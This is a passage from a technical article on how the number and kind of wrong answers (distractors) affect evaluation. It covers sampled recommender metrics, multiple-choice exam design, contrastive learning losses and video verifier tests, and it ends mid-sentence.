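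Their other main correction replaces the measure with a new set of values, $\hat M(1)$ to $\hat M(K+1)$, one for each possible rank in the sample. The evaluator chooses them to minimize

$$\sum_{r=1}^{n}\left\{\left(E[\hat M(\tilde r)\mid r]-M(r)\right)^2+\gamma\,\text{Var}[\hat M(\tilde r)\mid r]\right\}.$$

The first term is the squared bias, the error that would remain after endless repetition. It generally can't be zero at every rank, because there are only K + 1 values to choose and n ranks to match. The values that minimize it tend to swing between high and low, so the result depends heavily on which items the evaluator draws. The second term penalizes this variance, so a larger γ gives steadier results but more bias.

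On the MovieLens data, uncorrected scores needed more than 1,000 sampled films, about a third of the catalogue, to rank X and Y correctly. With the correction at γ = 0.1, fewer than 60 were enough. Under this correction, the better recommender scored higher more than 90 times out of 100 in every comparison except Y against Z on reciprocal rank. Krichene and Rendle still advise against sampling wherever a full ranking is possible.

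### The blind spot

Other researchers tried to recover the full result from the sample. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024), a dissertation, describes ways to estimate how often the relevant item falls at each rank in the full catalogue. One version looks for the distribution of full ranks that makes the observed sample ranks most likely. The evaluator can then calculate any measure from that distribution. Zheng and colleagues similarly fitted a distribution of U to predict accuracy with more classes.

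Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, used these estimated ranks in a new correction that also accounts for the number of users. Random errors average out as the number of users grows, so the correction can put more weight on reducing bias. For samples of 100, its average error for hit rates at 1 to 50 was about 3% to 5% of the true value on data from Pinterest and 4% to 15% on data from Yelp.

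They found that errors grew towards the top of the list, which they call a blind spot. If an item comes first in a sample of 100 from a catalogue of 10,000, it probably ranks in about the top 100 in the full catalogue. The sample contains almost no information about whether it is first or fiftieth there, and no correction can supply that information.

One solution is to sample more items only where needed. If the relevant item ranks first, the evaluator keeps doubling the sample until another item outranks it or the sample reaches a limit, which was 3,200 in the experiments. On the Pinterest data, this method used about 260 to 310 items per user on average and reduced the error in NDCG to between 1.4% and 1.8%, compared with 2.6% to 4.3% for fixed samples of 500.

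Choosing the best of five recommenders was still difficult, because an error of less than 2% can be larger than the difference between two good recommenders. The adaptive method picked the right one on NDCG at 10 in 84 of 100 repetitions, compared with 58 to 60 for fixed samples of similar size. On average precision, which equals reciprocal rank when there is one relevant item, it was right in 68.

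### Sampling popular items more often

Some researchers sample items in proportion to their popularity, hoping to make the sample better reflect what people choose. The binomial formula still applies, but U becomes a weighted share, in which ranking the correct item above a popular one counts for more than ranking it above an obscure one. This penalizes a recommender that tends to place popular items too high.

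Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho (2021), in *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation*, compared both kinds of sampling with full rankings. They tested four neural networks that predict a user's next choice from earlier ones, using five datasets and 100 sampled items. The table shows how well the sampled and full results agreed on the order of the models by hit rate at 10. Agreement is measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two orders agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

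| Dataset | Uniform sampling | Popularity sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| Amazon Games | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| MovieLens 20M | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Steam | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Neither sampling method put the models in the same order as the full rankings on any dataset. BERT4Rec, then considered the best model of its kind, came first on all five datasets with popularity sampling, but in the full rankings it came first on two and last on two others.

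With only four models, one changed pair moves τ by one third, and some of the differences were small. But larger samples did not reliably help. On Amazon Beauty, the order was still unstable with a sample of almost half of the 54,542 items. On Amazon Games, most sample sizes gave the same order as ranking against all items, and Dallmann and colleagues could not explain the difference from the datasets' basic statistics.

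### Can a sample be better than the full catalogue?

All these studies treat the full ranking as the right answer. Cañamares and Castells question this, partly because a full ranking counts every unrated item as wrong, although the user might have liked some of them. They used Yahoo! R3, a music dataset that includes a survey in which 5,400 users each rated ten randomly chosen songs. These ratings avoid the bias that comes from people choosing what to rate.

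They ranked eight versions of common recommenders on the survey ratings, and then on ordinary ratings with different numbers of unrated songs added as distractors. The two rankings agreed best with 100 added songs for hit-based measures and 20 for NDCG, and less well with no added songs or the full catalogue of about 1,000.

Ties are a likely explanation. Most recommenders tie at zero in a very large catalogue because they put nothing relevant in a user's top ten, and they tie again in a very small set because almost everything makes the top ten. *Discriminative power*, the ability of a test to tell two systems apart, is highest somewhere in between. On Yahoo! R3, ties were fewest at almost the same set sizes where results agreed best with the survey. On MovieLens 1M, which has no such survey, ties were fewest with about 50 added films for NDCG and 200 for the other measures.

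The evidence for a best sample size comes from one set of random ratings, and Cañamares and Castells accept that the close match between the two results may be partly due to chance. Their smallest tests also used a different kind of distractor, because with no unrated songs added, the only wrong items were songs the user had rated poorly.

*Methodological and Extrinsic Challenges in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Liu, 2025) describes a larger comparison that Liu, Alan Medlar and Dorota Glowacka presented at the RecSys conference in 2023. It covers 52 algorithms on three datasets. Samples of 100 or fewer items gave the fewest ties about 81% of the time. Larger samples agreed better with the full ranking, but even samples of 50 or 100 items agreed closely with it when they were drawn uniformly for the two film datasets and by popularity for Amazon books.

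This finding is more encouraging than Dallmann and colleagues' results, but doesn't necessarily conflict with them. A set of 52 algorithms probably includes many pairs whose performance differs so much that any reasonable test would order them correctly, whereas researchers usually want to compare the best few. An evaluator also can't tell which kind of sampling is right for a new dataset without doing the full ranking that sampling was meant to avoid.

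Liu also removed ratings from the test data to see how much the rankings would change. They changed little when ratings were removed at random, with agreement staying above about 0.8. When the removals depended on how popular the items were, agreement fell as low as 0.3, and rankings based on small samples changed less than those based on large ones.

Fewer ties are useful only if the differences found are real. Krichene and Rendle's sampled test separated X from Z very reliably but put them in the wrong order. Cañamares and Castells have better evidence because they checked the order against independent ratings, which few datasets allow.

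Many researchers now favor full rankings. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) lists sampling among four severe flaws in published tests. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) argues for using full rankings to test models that predict new links in a changing network, such as which user will interact with which page. Its tests rank every possible destination, so researchers can't influence a comparison through their choice of sampling method or K.

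### From catalogues to answers

The same binomial formula applies to a reward model or verifier that scores each answer alone, if the evaluator draws distractors independently from a fixed pool. Here too, beating three distractors doesn't show whether the correct answer outscores 90% of the pool or 99.99% of it. Li and colleagues' remedy could also work here, with the evaluator generating more wrong answers only for questions where the correct one still ranks first.

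The corrections for catalogue size do not carry over, because they require a known n. The question about Maya's pencils has infinitely many wrong answers, and each could come with any number of explanations. An evaluator can define a pool by choosing a source, such as one language model with fixed settings, but another model would make different mistakes and give a different U. An evaluator of reward models also has no full ranking to check the sample against, and so can't repeat the comparison that exposed the problem in recommendation.

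In some uses, however, a full ranking is unnecessary. A recommender has to find a few good items in the whole catalogue, so a sample of 100 is only a substitute for that task. But a verifier that chooses the best of 16 answers only has to compare those 16. A test with one correct answer and 15 wrong ones from the same language model is therefore the same size as the real task, at least for questions on which the model would give one correct answer in 16.

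## How many wrong options does a multiple-choice question need?

Exam writers usually invent every distractor by hand, so they have a strong reason to ask how many they need. Most write four or five options per question, including the correct one. Researchers in educational testing have recommended three options for about a century, partly because of a mathematical argument and partly because examinees ignore many of the distractors in ordinary exams.

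### A fixed total of options

In 1964 the psychologist Amos Tversky asked how a test writer should divide a fixed total of options among questions. An exam of n questions with m options each allows $m^n$ different patterns of answers. Tversky assumed that an exam with more possible patterns is better at telling examinees apart. With 12 options in all, the possibilities include these:

| Questions | Options per question | Possible patterns |
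|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 |
| 4 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 |

T options can be divided into T/m questions with m options each, which allow $m^{T/m}$ answer patterns. This number is largest when m is e, about 2.72, and the best whole number is three. The advantage of three options grows with the length of the exam. With 120 options, 40 three-option questions allow about ten times as many patterns as 30 four-option questions. Three options also give the smallest chance of a perfect score by guessing, as Loudon and Macias-Muñoz (2018) note in *Item statistics derived from three-option versions of multiple-choice questions*.

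The count treats 48 and 57 as different answers to the pencil question, but most exams record only whether an answer is right. If we count only patterns of right and wrong answers, six questions allow 64 and four allow only 16, which favors two-option questions. However, a correct answer to a two-option question is weaker evidence of knowledge, because a guess is right half the time.

Tversky also assumed that effort grows in proportion to the number of options, so that four three-option questions take as long as three four-option ones. This ignores the time it takes to read the question itself. Loudon and Macias-Muñoz credit this objection to a researcher named Grier, who found that the best number of options rises as the question takes longer to read. If reading the question takes as long as reading c options, the m that allows the most patterns in a fixed time satisfies

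$$m(\ln m - 1) = c.$$

With c = 0, this gives Tversky's 2.72. With c = 3, it gives about 5.

In *Optimal Number of Options*, Budescu and Nevo (1985) checked the assumption by timing people on three tests with two, three, four and five options per question. People worked more slowly when there were more options, but not in the proportion that the theory required.

*Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions* (Al-lawama and Kumwenda, 2023) reports more recent timings from a small randomized trial at the University of Jordan. Final-year medical students answered the same 50 questions with either three or five options, and 53 students finished. They took 40 seconds per question with three options and 55 with five. If time were proportional to the number of options, the three-option questions would have taken only 33 seconds. Assuming every option takes the same time, each one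 took about 7.5 seconds and the question itself 17.5. With those times, four and five options score almost the same on Tversky's count, and both score higher than three.

So the mathematical argument doesn't prove that three is best. It also wrongly assumes that examinees find all the distractors equally tempting.

### Distractors that almost nobody chooses

*Distractor analysis* uses examinees' answers to find out which wrong options function. By the usual rule, a distractor functions if at least 5% of examinees choose it and weaker examinees choose it more often than stronger ones. Otherwise it is called non-functioning.

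The psychologists Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing applied this kind of analysis to 477 questions from four tests in 1993. *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed, 2009) reports that over 38% of the distractors in these tests each attracted fewer than 5% of examinees. Only 1.1% to 8.4% of the questions, depending on the test, had three working distractors, and none of the five-option questions had four. Haladyna and Downing concluded that three options may be a "natural limit" for most question writers.

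Tarrant and colleagues got similar results from 514 four-option questions that teachers had written for nursing exams in Hong Kong. About half of the distractors worked, and one in ten attracted nobody. The average question had 1.54 working distractors, and only 13.8% of questions had all three working. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* found that 55.3% of 1,920 distractors did not work.

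However, the 5% rule is too strict for easy questions. If 82% of examinees answer correctly and the rest divide evenly among four distractors, each attracts 4.5%, so all four fail. Raymond, Stevens and Bucak (2018), in *The optimal number of options for multiple-choice questions on high-stakes tests*, propose a threshold that depends on the share of correct answers, $p_c$:

$$\text{threshold} = 0.1 \times (1 - p_c).$$

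The new rule's cutoff is 5% when half of the examinees answer correctly and 1% when 90% do. Raymond and colleagues tried both rules on 840 five-option questions from a licensing exam for doctors. Under the fixed 5% rule, 13.1% of the questions had at least three working distractors, compared with 47.3% under the new rule. The result under the new rule therefore gives some support to using four options, though only 13% of questions had a fourth working distractor. As they say, any such cutoff is arbitrary.

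Counting working distractors also doesn't show how examinees divide among them. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, measure this with entropy, which is high when wrong answers spread evenly and low when they concentrate on one option. Suppose 16 of 20 students get a question wrong. If all 16 chose the same option, they probably share a misconception, whereas an even spread suggests guessing. Under the 5% rule, the question has only one working distractor in the first case and four in the second, but the first result is more useful to a teacher. On the lowest-entropy questions of a standard mechanics test, most wrong answers matched a misconception that earlier researchers had identified in interviews.

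### What happens with fewer options

The main evidence for three options is a 2005 meta-analysis by Rodriguez, *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items*. It combined 27 articles spanning 80 years. Raymond and colleagues count 43 studies in those articles. Most of the studies tested schoolchildren, and only seven involved professional exams.

Rodriguez's meta-analysis looked at difficulty, discrimination and reliability. *Difficulty* is the share of examinees who answer a question correctly, so a higher figure means an easier question. *Discrimination* is how much better strong examinees do on a question than weak ones. *Reliability* estimates, from 0 to 1, how well people's scores would agree if they took an equivalent exam. According to Tarrant and colleagues, going from four options to three raised the share of correct answers by 0.04, discrimination by 0.03 and reliability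 by 0.02. Al-lawama and Kumwenda say the same meta-analysis found that fewer options reduced discrimination, though only slightly between five and three. The two accounts may refer to different comparisons, and neither suggests a large effect.

Rodriguez argues for three options because they save time. If each question is nearly as good with three options, the exam can use that time to include more questions and cover more of the subject. The older advice was to write as many plausible distractors as feasible. According to Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018), Rodriguez did not reject that advice but added that only three options are feasible in most cases.

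Raymond and colleagues simulated the removal of distractors from the licensing exam. When they deleted an option, they reassigned the examinees who had chosen it to the remaining options at random. Reliability changed as follows:

| Distractors left | After deleting the least popular | After deleting at random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| 3 | 0.880 | 0.874 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.855 |

Adding questions could make up for these small losses in reliability. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with exam length, about 17% more questions would bring 0.867 back up to 0.884, and 29% more would do the same for 0.855. At the speeds in the Jordanian trial, switching from five options to three would make room for about 38% more questions in the same time. The time saved would probably be smaller on the licensing exam, where most questions describe a patient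 at some length.

Experiments that give real examinees the same questions with different numbers of options also mostly find small effects. Loudon and Macias-Muñoz tested 138 questions with 662 physiology students, using three versions of each exam. Questions with more options were slightly harder and did a little better on one measure of discrimination but not on another.

More options sometimes help. In *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task*, 150 questions had an average discrimination of 0.25 with five options and 0.22 with four. The fifth option added only about two seconds to the median response time, so the developers kept it. Guo, Zu and Kyllonen (2018), in *A Simulation-Based Method for Finding the Optimal Number of Options*, started from an eight-option exam and concluded that about five was best. Loudon and Macias-Muñoz also mention medical questions that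 list 9 to 23 possible diagnoses and work better than five-option versions. A long list of real diseases can supply many plausible wrong answers.

The best number may also depend on the examinees. *Advances in Item Design* reports the testing theorist Lord's argument that two options are best for high achievers and four or five for low achievers. This is probably because low achievers guess more, so their scores benefit more from a lower chance of guessing correctly.

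The number of options can vary from question to question within a test. *Fixed or mixed* compared three versions of a 48-question test on monitoring babies before birth. Reliability was 0.78 with three options per question, 0.79 with four and 0.82 when the number varied. The differences are small, but they suggest that test writers can stop adding distractors when they run out of plausible ones without making the test less reliable.

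### From four options to ten

Developers of tests for language models have instead added more wrong options. MMLU, a 2020 test of knowledge in 57 subjects, has four options per question. By 2024 the best models were scoring close to 90% on it, so Yubo Wang and colleagues released a harder version, MMLU-Pro, with up to ten options. Models scored 16 to 33 percentage points lower on it. Their scores also depended less on the wording of the prompt, varying by about 2 points across 24 prompt styles, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU.

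Wang's team changed much more than the number of options. They removed questions that most of a group of eight smaller models had answered correctly, added harder ones from other sources, and had a language model write the extra distractors.

A rough calculation suggests that the lower chance of guessing correctly explains little of the drop in scores from MMLU to MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. Suppose a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest. To score 88.7% with MMLU's four options, it must answer 84.9% of the questions without guessing. With MMLU-Pro's ten options, it would then score 86.4%. The change in guessing therefore accounts for about 2 of the 16 points. The remaining 14 must come from harder questions and more tempting distractors, in unknown proportions.

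The smaller effect of wording is equally hard to attribute. Having ten options may have contributed, because it makes lucky guesses less likely and models may change their guesses more readily than answers they know. But the questions were also different, and many required more reasoning. To isolate the effect of the number of options, an evaluator would have to give the same models the same questions with four, six, eight and ten options drawn from one pool.

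The drop was temporary, whatever its cause. By the end of 2025, the leading models scored about 90% on MMLU-Pro, roughly what their predecessors had scored on MMLU.

### Distractor analysis without examinees

Even when a language model answers correctly, its probabilities can show how strongly it favors each option. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, set aside the option the model picks and measure how evenly it divides the remaining probability among the others. Their measure, normalized residual entropy, is 1 when the split is even and close to 0 when one option gets nearly everything. For example, a model that gives four options 70%, 28%, 1% and 1% has a residual entropy of 0.27, while one that gives them 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has a residual entropy of 1.

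They tested three small open models on 1,000 four-option questions from each of four benchmarks. The average residual entropy ranged from 0.49 on CommonsenseQA to 0.57 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and was 0.54 on MMLU. It would be 0.63 if two of the three remaining options shared the probability equally and the third got none. So on average the remaining probability is concentrated on fewer alternatives than the format provides, much as human examinees concentrate on fewer. The comparison with examinees is loose because the remaining options include the correct one whenever the model is wrong.

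Residual entropy is not much use for finding weak distractors in a particular question, because Song and Park found almost no correlation between models in the residual entropy of individual questions. They use it only to describe whole benchmarks. If few of 1,000 students choose an option, an exam writer can delete it and expect that next year's students would have ignored it too. A benchmark developer has less reason to expect that other models will ignore a distractor because one model does.

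Song and Park also replaced the distractors with names of unrelated cities. The questions still had four options, but anyone who understood them could discard three immediately. Human reviewers checked the questions that models still got wrong, since some might have errors in the answer key.

### How far the comparison with scorers goes

Exam research applies most directly to a language model that reads all the options and picks one. Many reward models and verifiers score each answer separately, so several parts of the argument change for them.

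A student can rule out options before guessing. On the pencil question, a student might reject 57 because Maya started with only 48 pencils, and 7 because it is far too small. That leaves 39, 48 and 37, so a guess has a one in three chance of being right instead of one in five. A scorer that rates each answer alone can't use the other options this way.

The idea of a working distractor also applies to a separate scorer, where it means a wrong answer that at least some of the tested scorers place above the correct one. An evaluator can find more of these than an exam writer can, because an examinee reveals only a first choice. If 48 and 37 both outscored the correct answer, 39, the scores would show both mistakes, but a student who found both tempting could choose only one. A distractor may therefore fail the 5% rule only because another option is more tempting.

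Tversky's assumption about effort fits these scorers better than it fits students. A reward model usually processes the question again with each answer, so the computation is roughly proportional to the number of candidates. The count of patterns also applies if the evaluator records the correct answer's rank, which has m possible values. Three candidates would then again be best for a fixed amount of scoring, though the cost of obtaining questions and answers also matters.

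But exam researchers and evaluators of scorers want different things from a test. Exam researchers mainly study how consistently a test ranks people and how well each question separates strong examinees from weak ones. A nurse who passes a three-option exam isn't expected to choose among 100 treatments at once, but a verifier may have to choose among 100 solutions. A test with two distractors could rank verifiers very consistently and still fail to predict how well they choose among 100 solutions, as in the earlier example of scorers C and D.

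The "natural limit" of three options also depends on who writes the distractors. Teachers run out of plausible mistakes after about two, while a language model can produce hundreds of wrong solutions to a math problem at little cost. Many of those solutions may repeat the same mistake, however, so they can add less to a test than the same number of distinct mistakes would.

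## When does the kind of wrong answer matter more than the number?

An evaluator with hundreds of wrong solutions from a language model must choose which to use as distractors. Researchers have studied this choice closely in contrastive learning, a way of training neural networks on unlabeled data. The network receives an item, its true match and K distractors, and learns to give the match the highest score. For example, the item and its match might be two crops of the same photo, and the distractors might be crops of other photos. Training repeats this test with K + 1 candidates millions of times, and researchers can change the distractors to see how that affects what the network learns.

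### The InfoNCE loss and its ceiling

The most common training loss is InfoNCE, introduced by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. If the match has score $s_0$ and the distractors have scores $s_1$ to $s_K$, the loss is

$$L = -E\left[\log_2 \frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0}+e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_K}}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that the scores assign to the match. With one distractor, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss that developers use to train reward models. For the pencil question, the correct answer, 39, has a probability of 0.30 among the five candidates, so the loss is 1.74 bits. If all five scores were equal, the loss would be 2.32 bits.

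The loss also leads to an estimate of *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit halves the possibilities. Before the network scores anything, each of the K + 1 candidates is equally likely to be the match, so the uncertainty is log₂(K + 1) bits. The loss measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and the difference is what the scores have contributed. If the distractors are random draws from the whole pool, this contribution can't exceed the true mutual information I between an item and its match:

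$$I \ge \log_2(K+1) - L.$$

The loss is never negative, because a probability is never above 1. The estimate on the right therefore can't exceed log₂(K + 1), however good the scorer is. The limit is 1 bit with one distractor, 2 bits with three and 3.3 bits with nine.

Suppose one scorer can narrow the pool down to a tenth that always includes the correct answer, and another can narrow it to a thousandth. Neither can distinguish between the answers on its shortlist. Their true information is 3.32 and 9.97 bits, but the estimates depend on K:

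| Distractors (K) | Ceiling (bits) | Shortlist of 1 in 10 | Shortlist of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 3.32 | 2.55 | 3.31 |
| 999 | 9.97 | 3.32 | 9.14 |

In pairwise comparisons, the two scorers differ by only 0.1 bits, although one has narrowed the pool a hundred times further. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the true mutual information probably exceeds the ceiling for complex data such as natural images.

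The ceiling on what the loss can measure does not limit what a network can learn. Van den Oord's team showed that the ideal scores are the same for any number of distractors. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025), Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their modified loss gave much better estimates, but networks trained with it did no better on later tasks.

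The shortlist example also shows that one well-chosen distractor can replace many random ones. A random distractor lands on the second scorer's shortlist only once in a thousand draws, so it takes a very long list to expose the scorer's weakness. With one distractor taken from the shortlist, the same scorer could only guess. More generally, if a correct answer outscores a share U of the pool, an evaluator needs 1/(1 − U) random draws on average to find a wrong answer that beats it, but only one distractor if they already know what kind of wrong answer the scorer rates too highly.

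### Why the highest-scoring distractors dominate

Most versions of InfoNCE divide every score by a constant τ, called the temperature, before computing the probabilities. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked out how strongly training then pushes each score. The push on a distractor is proportional to its probability, so distractor j receives this share of the total push on the distractors:

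$$\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau}+\dots+e^{s_K/\tau}}.$$

For the pencil question, the shares are:

| Wrong answer | Score | τ = 5 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.6 | 35% | 70% | 91% |
| 37 | 1.4 | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| 57 | 0.3 | 22% | 7% | 1% |
| 7 | −1.2 | 16% | 2% | 0% |

At a very high temperature, every distractor counts equally, much as in all-pairs accuracy. As the temperature approaches zero, only the highest-scoring distractor matters, and the loss is zero if the correct answer outscores it, which is also the condition for success in top-1 accuracy.

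Wang and Liu found that the network learned nothing useful at the low-temperature extreme and did clearly worse at the equal-weight extreme than with ordinary InfoNCE. But when they discarded the easy distractors, equal weighting became competitive, which suggests that much of InfoNCE's benefit comes from its focus on hard ones.

Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, measured how much the easy distractors contribute. They trained image networks on different slices of the distractors, sorted by their similarity to the query image as computed by the network at that point in training, and tested each network on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photos. Training on only the hardest 5%, those most similar to the query, came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy from training on all the distractors. The next hardest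 5% fell 15 points short, and the 5% after that fell 47 points short. The easiest 95% fell about 5 points short, despite being 19 times as numerous as the hardest 5%.

However, removing the very hardest 0.1% slightly improved accuracy, because many of those images showed the same kind of object as the query and so were not really wrong.

### Do more distractors keep helping?

Two groups have reached apparently opposite conclusions about the best number of distractors. Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, describe a trade-off. More distractors cover more of the classes that the network has to tell apart, but they also make it more likely that some distractor belongs to the same class as the correct match. With N equally common classes and K distractors, the chance that this happens at least once is $1-(1-1/N)^K$,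 or 63% for 100 distractors and 100 classes. In their analysis, the best number of distractors is roughly the number of classes.

Ash and colleagues tested this on sentences from up to 3,029 Wikipedia articles, where the network had to learn which sentences came from the same article. Earlier experiments had usually increased the number of distractors and the batch size together, so they varied the two separately. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 50 distractors and declined slowly after a peak. Preventing collisions raised accuracy by up to 1.5%. Results on images were mixed, and on one dataset of house numbers, the number of distractors made almost no difference when the matches were different images of the same digit.

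In *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?*, Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022) objected that Ash's team analyzed an upper limit on the error, which can rise while the error itself stays the same. They proved that if the classes are equally common and do not overlap, the network that minimizes the loss is equally good for any number of distractors. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, accuracy rose steadily as the number of distractors increased from one to 512.

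The two results are compatible because the proof concerns a network that has reached the lowest possible loss, and real training may stop short of that, especially with many distractors. The disputed effect is also small. Researchers have mostly reported declines of 1 to 2 percentage points, and Ash's team found the decline mild compared with the early gains.

Only some of these training results apply to testing. The number of distractors affects how well training converges, but a test leaves the scorer unchanged, so finding that 512 distractors train a better network doesn't mean a test needs 512. The results about difficulty are more relevant. Easy distractors contribute little to either training or top-1 accuracy because the network already gives them low scores. Coverage also matters in both cases, because a test reveals a scorer's weakness only if it includes a distractor that triggers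 it.

### Ten copies of one mistake

Suppose a language model gets the pencil question wrong in four ways. It answers 48 in 70% of its wrong solutions, 37 in 20%, 57 in 7% and 7 in 3%. Three random wrong solutions contain 1.7 different answers on average, and ten contain only 2.7. Even if there were ten equally common wrong answers, it would take about 29 random wrong solutions on average to see all of them.

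The number of different mistakes among the distractors can change the score a lot. If a scorer has a 90% chance of rejecting each mistake, and these chances are independent, it rejects all of ten different mistakes 35% of the time. If all ten distractors make the same mistake and the scorer treats them alike, it rejects them all 90% of the time, the same as for a single distractor. With three different mistakes among the ten, the figure is 73%. An evaluator who reports only that K = 10 hides this difference. Near-copies do make the test harder if the scorer reacts to wording, since one of them may be phrased persuasively, but then the test partly measures how the scorer responds to phrasing.

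A different weakness of random distractors is that a scorer can sometimes rank the correct answer above them without judging correctness. A wrong answer borrowed from another question is off topic, and one written by a weaker model may be shorter or clumsier than the correct answer. If a scorer can rank the correct answer above every distractor in the pool just by preferring longer answers, U is 1 and $U^K$ is 1 for every K, so adding more distractors from that pool will never expose the problem. Evaluators of reward models can reduce this risk by varying the style of the distractors or taking them from several models.

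Van den Oord's team trained a network on speech by having it pick out the true continuation of a recording from among distractors. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from what the network had learned. Accuracy was 57.3% when the distractors came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. A likely reason is that the network could use the voice to rule out distractors from other speakers, which made learning the sounds less necessary.

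*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) describes the most informative distractors as those the network places close to the query but should place far away. In a test, such a distractor is a wrong answer that resembles the correct one in everything except what the scorer is supposed to check.

### The same number, a different kind

Weng and Huang (2026) tested such distractors in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*. A video verifier is a model that judges whether an answer agrees with a video. Every comparison in their main tests had one correct answer and one distractor, so changes in the results came from the kind of distractor, not the number of distractors.

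The first test used simple program-generated animations. In one task, a ball starts under one of three cups and the cups swap places four or six times. The frames show where the ball starts and which cups swap, but not where the ball is after each swap. The correct answer lists the ball's position at every step. One kind of distractor gives the wrong starting cup and then tracks every swap correctly. The other gives the right starting and ending cups but at least one wrong position in between. A verifier can reject the first kind by looking at the opening frame, but has to follow the swaps to reject the second. A second task replaced the cups with three switches, and a third used a counter.

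Six open models scored each list of positions separately, across 324 sets of programs. The table gives pairwise accuracy for the model Qwen3-VL-32B, with 95% intervals:

| Task | Wrong start | Right start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Cups | 0.94 (0.87 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.32 to 0.68) |
| Switches | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.94) | 0.56 (0.39 to 0.74) |
| Counter | 0.83 (0.69 to 0.96) | 0.56 (0.38 to 0.75) |

Across the six combinations of model and task that met Weng and Huang's criteria, accuracy fell from 0.85–0.96 to 0.46–0.58. The intervals for all six lower figures include the chance level, but they are too wide to prove that the models were only guessing. They are wide partly because they are meant to hold for all 864 estimates in this part of the study at once.

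These six cases were chosen partly because their drops were large, so they should not be treated as representative of all video verifiers. Weng and Huang set the criteria before looking at the drops, and they also report the combinations that did not meet them. For example, GLM-4.5V fell from 0.77 to 0.61 on the switches, and InternVL3.5-38B fell from 0.95 to 0.70 on the counter. Two weaker models performed close to chance against almost every kind of distractor.

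Some models scored low against the harder distractors even though they had the ability being tested. Weng and Huang made 60 pairs of videos with the same first and last frames but a different order of events. Both videos in a pair had the same two candidate answers, but the correct answer for the first was wrong for the second. A model succeeded only if it got both videos right, which a guesser would do 25% of the time. When the four models had to answer immediately, they succeeded on 2% to 9% of pairs, because they usually chose the same answer for both videos. When they could write out their reasoning first, Qwen succeeded on 100%, GLM on 90%, InternVL on 70% and Molmo2-8B on 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

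The hard part was working out the positions from the swaps. Giving the models the list of events as text hardly helped them answer immediately, but giving them the list of positions raised all four to 100%.

### Choosing a verifier with the wrong distractors

Weng and Huang then used 400 real videos. One question asks what state some jars are in when a cell phone first appears, and the correct statement is that they are partly hidden. One distractor denies the event, saying that the phone never appears. The other keeps the event but says the jars are fully visible. A verifier only has to detect the phone to reject the denial, but it has to check the jars to reject the changed detail. For each kind of distractor, two independent annotators both confirmed the correct statement and the distractor for 383 of the 400 videos.

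The verifiers saw both statements together and answered immediately. Weng and Huang averaged the results over the two possible orders, then repeated the test without the video. Finally, each verifier chose among five answers that another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had written for each video. The last column below shows how often the chosen answer was correct, with ranges where it was unclear whether a few answers were correct.

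| Verifier | Event denied | Event denied, no video | Detail changed | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.5% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 47.8–48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.6% | 8.3% | 65.5% | 53.3–53.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 63.3% | 51.0% | 59.0% | 50.5–50.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 37.5% | 37.4% | 59.4% | 46.5% |

InternVL scores 20 points higher than Qwen when the distractor denies the event, but 11 points lower when the distractor changes a detail. InternVL also rejected about three quarters of the denials without seeing the video, so most of its high score reflects a preference for statements that something happened. The same preference would have helped it reject any additional distractors of this kind.

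Weng and Huang measured how much accuracy is lost when a verifier is chosen using the wrong kind of distractor. They treated each model as two candidate verifiers, one that answers immediately and one that reasons first. They chose the best of the eight candidates on 320 videos, using either denials or changed details as distractors, then measured its accuracy against changed details on the other 80. They repeated this over 20 random divisions of the videos into five parts. Selecting by denials always picked InternVL answering immediately, which got 54.1% right on the held-out videos. Selecting by changed details picked one of the two Qwen versions, for an average of 63.0%. Selecting by denials therefore lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 15.3.

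The size of the cost is less certain than its direction:

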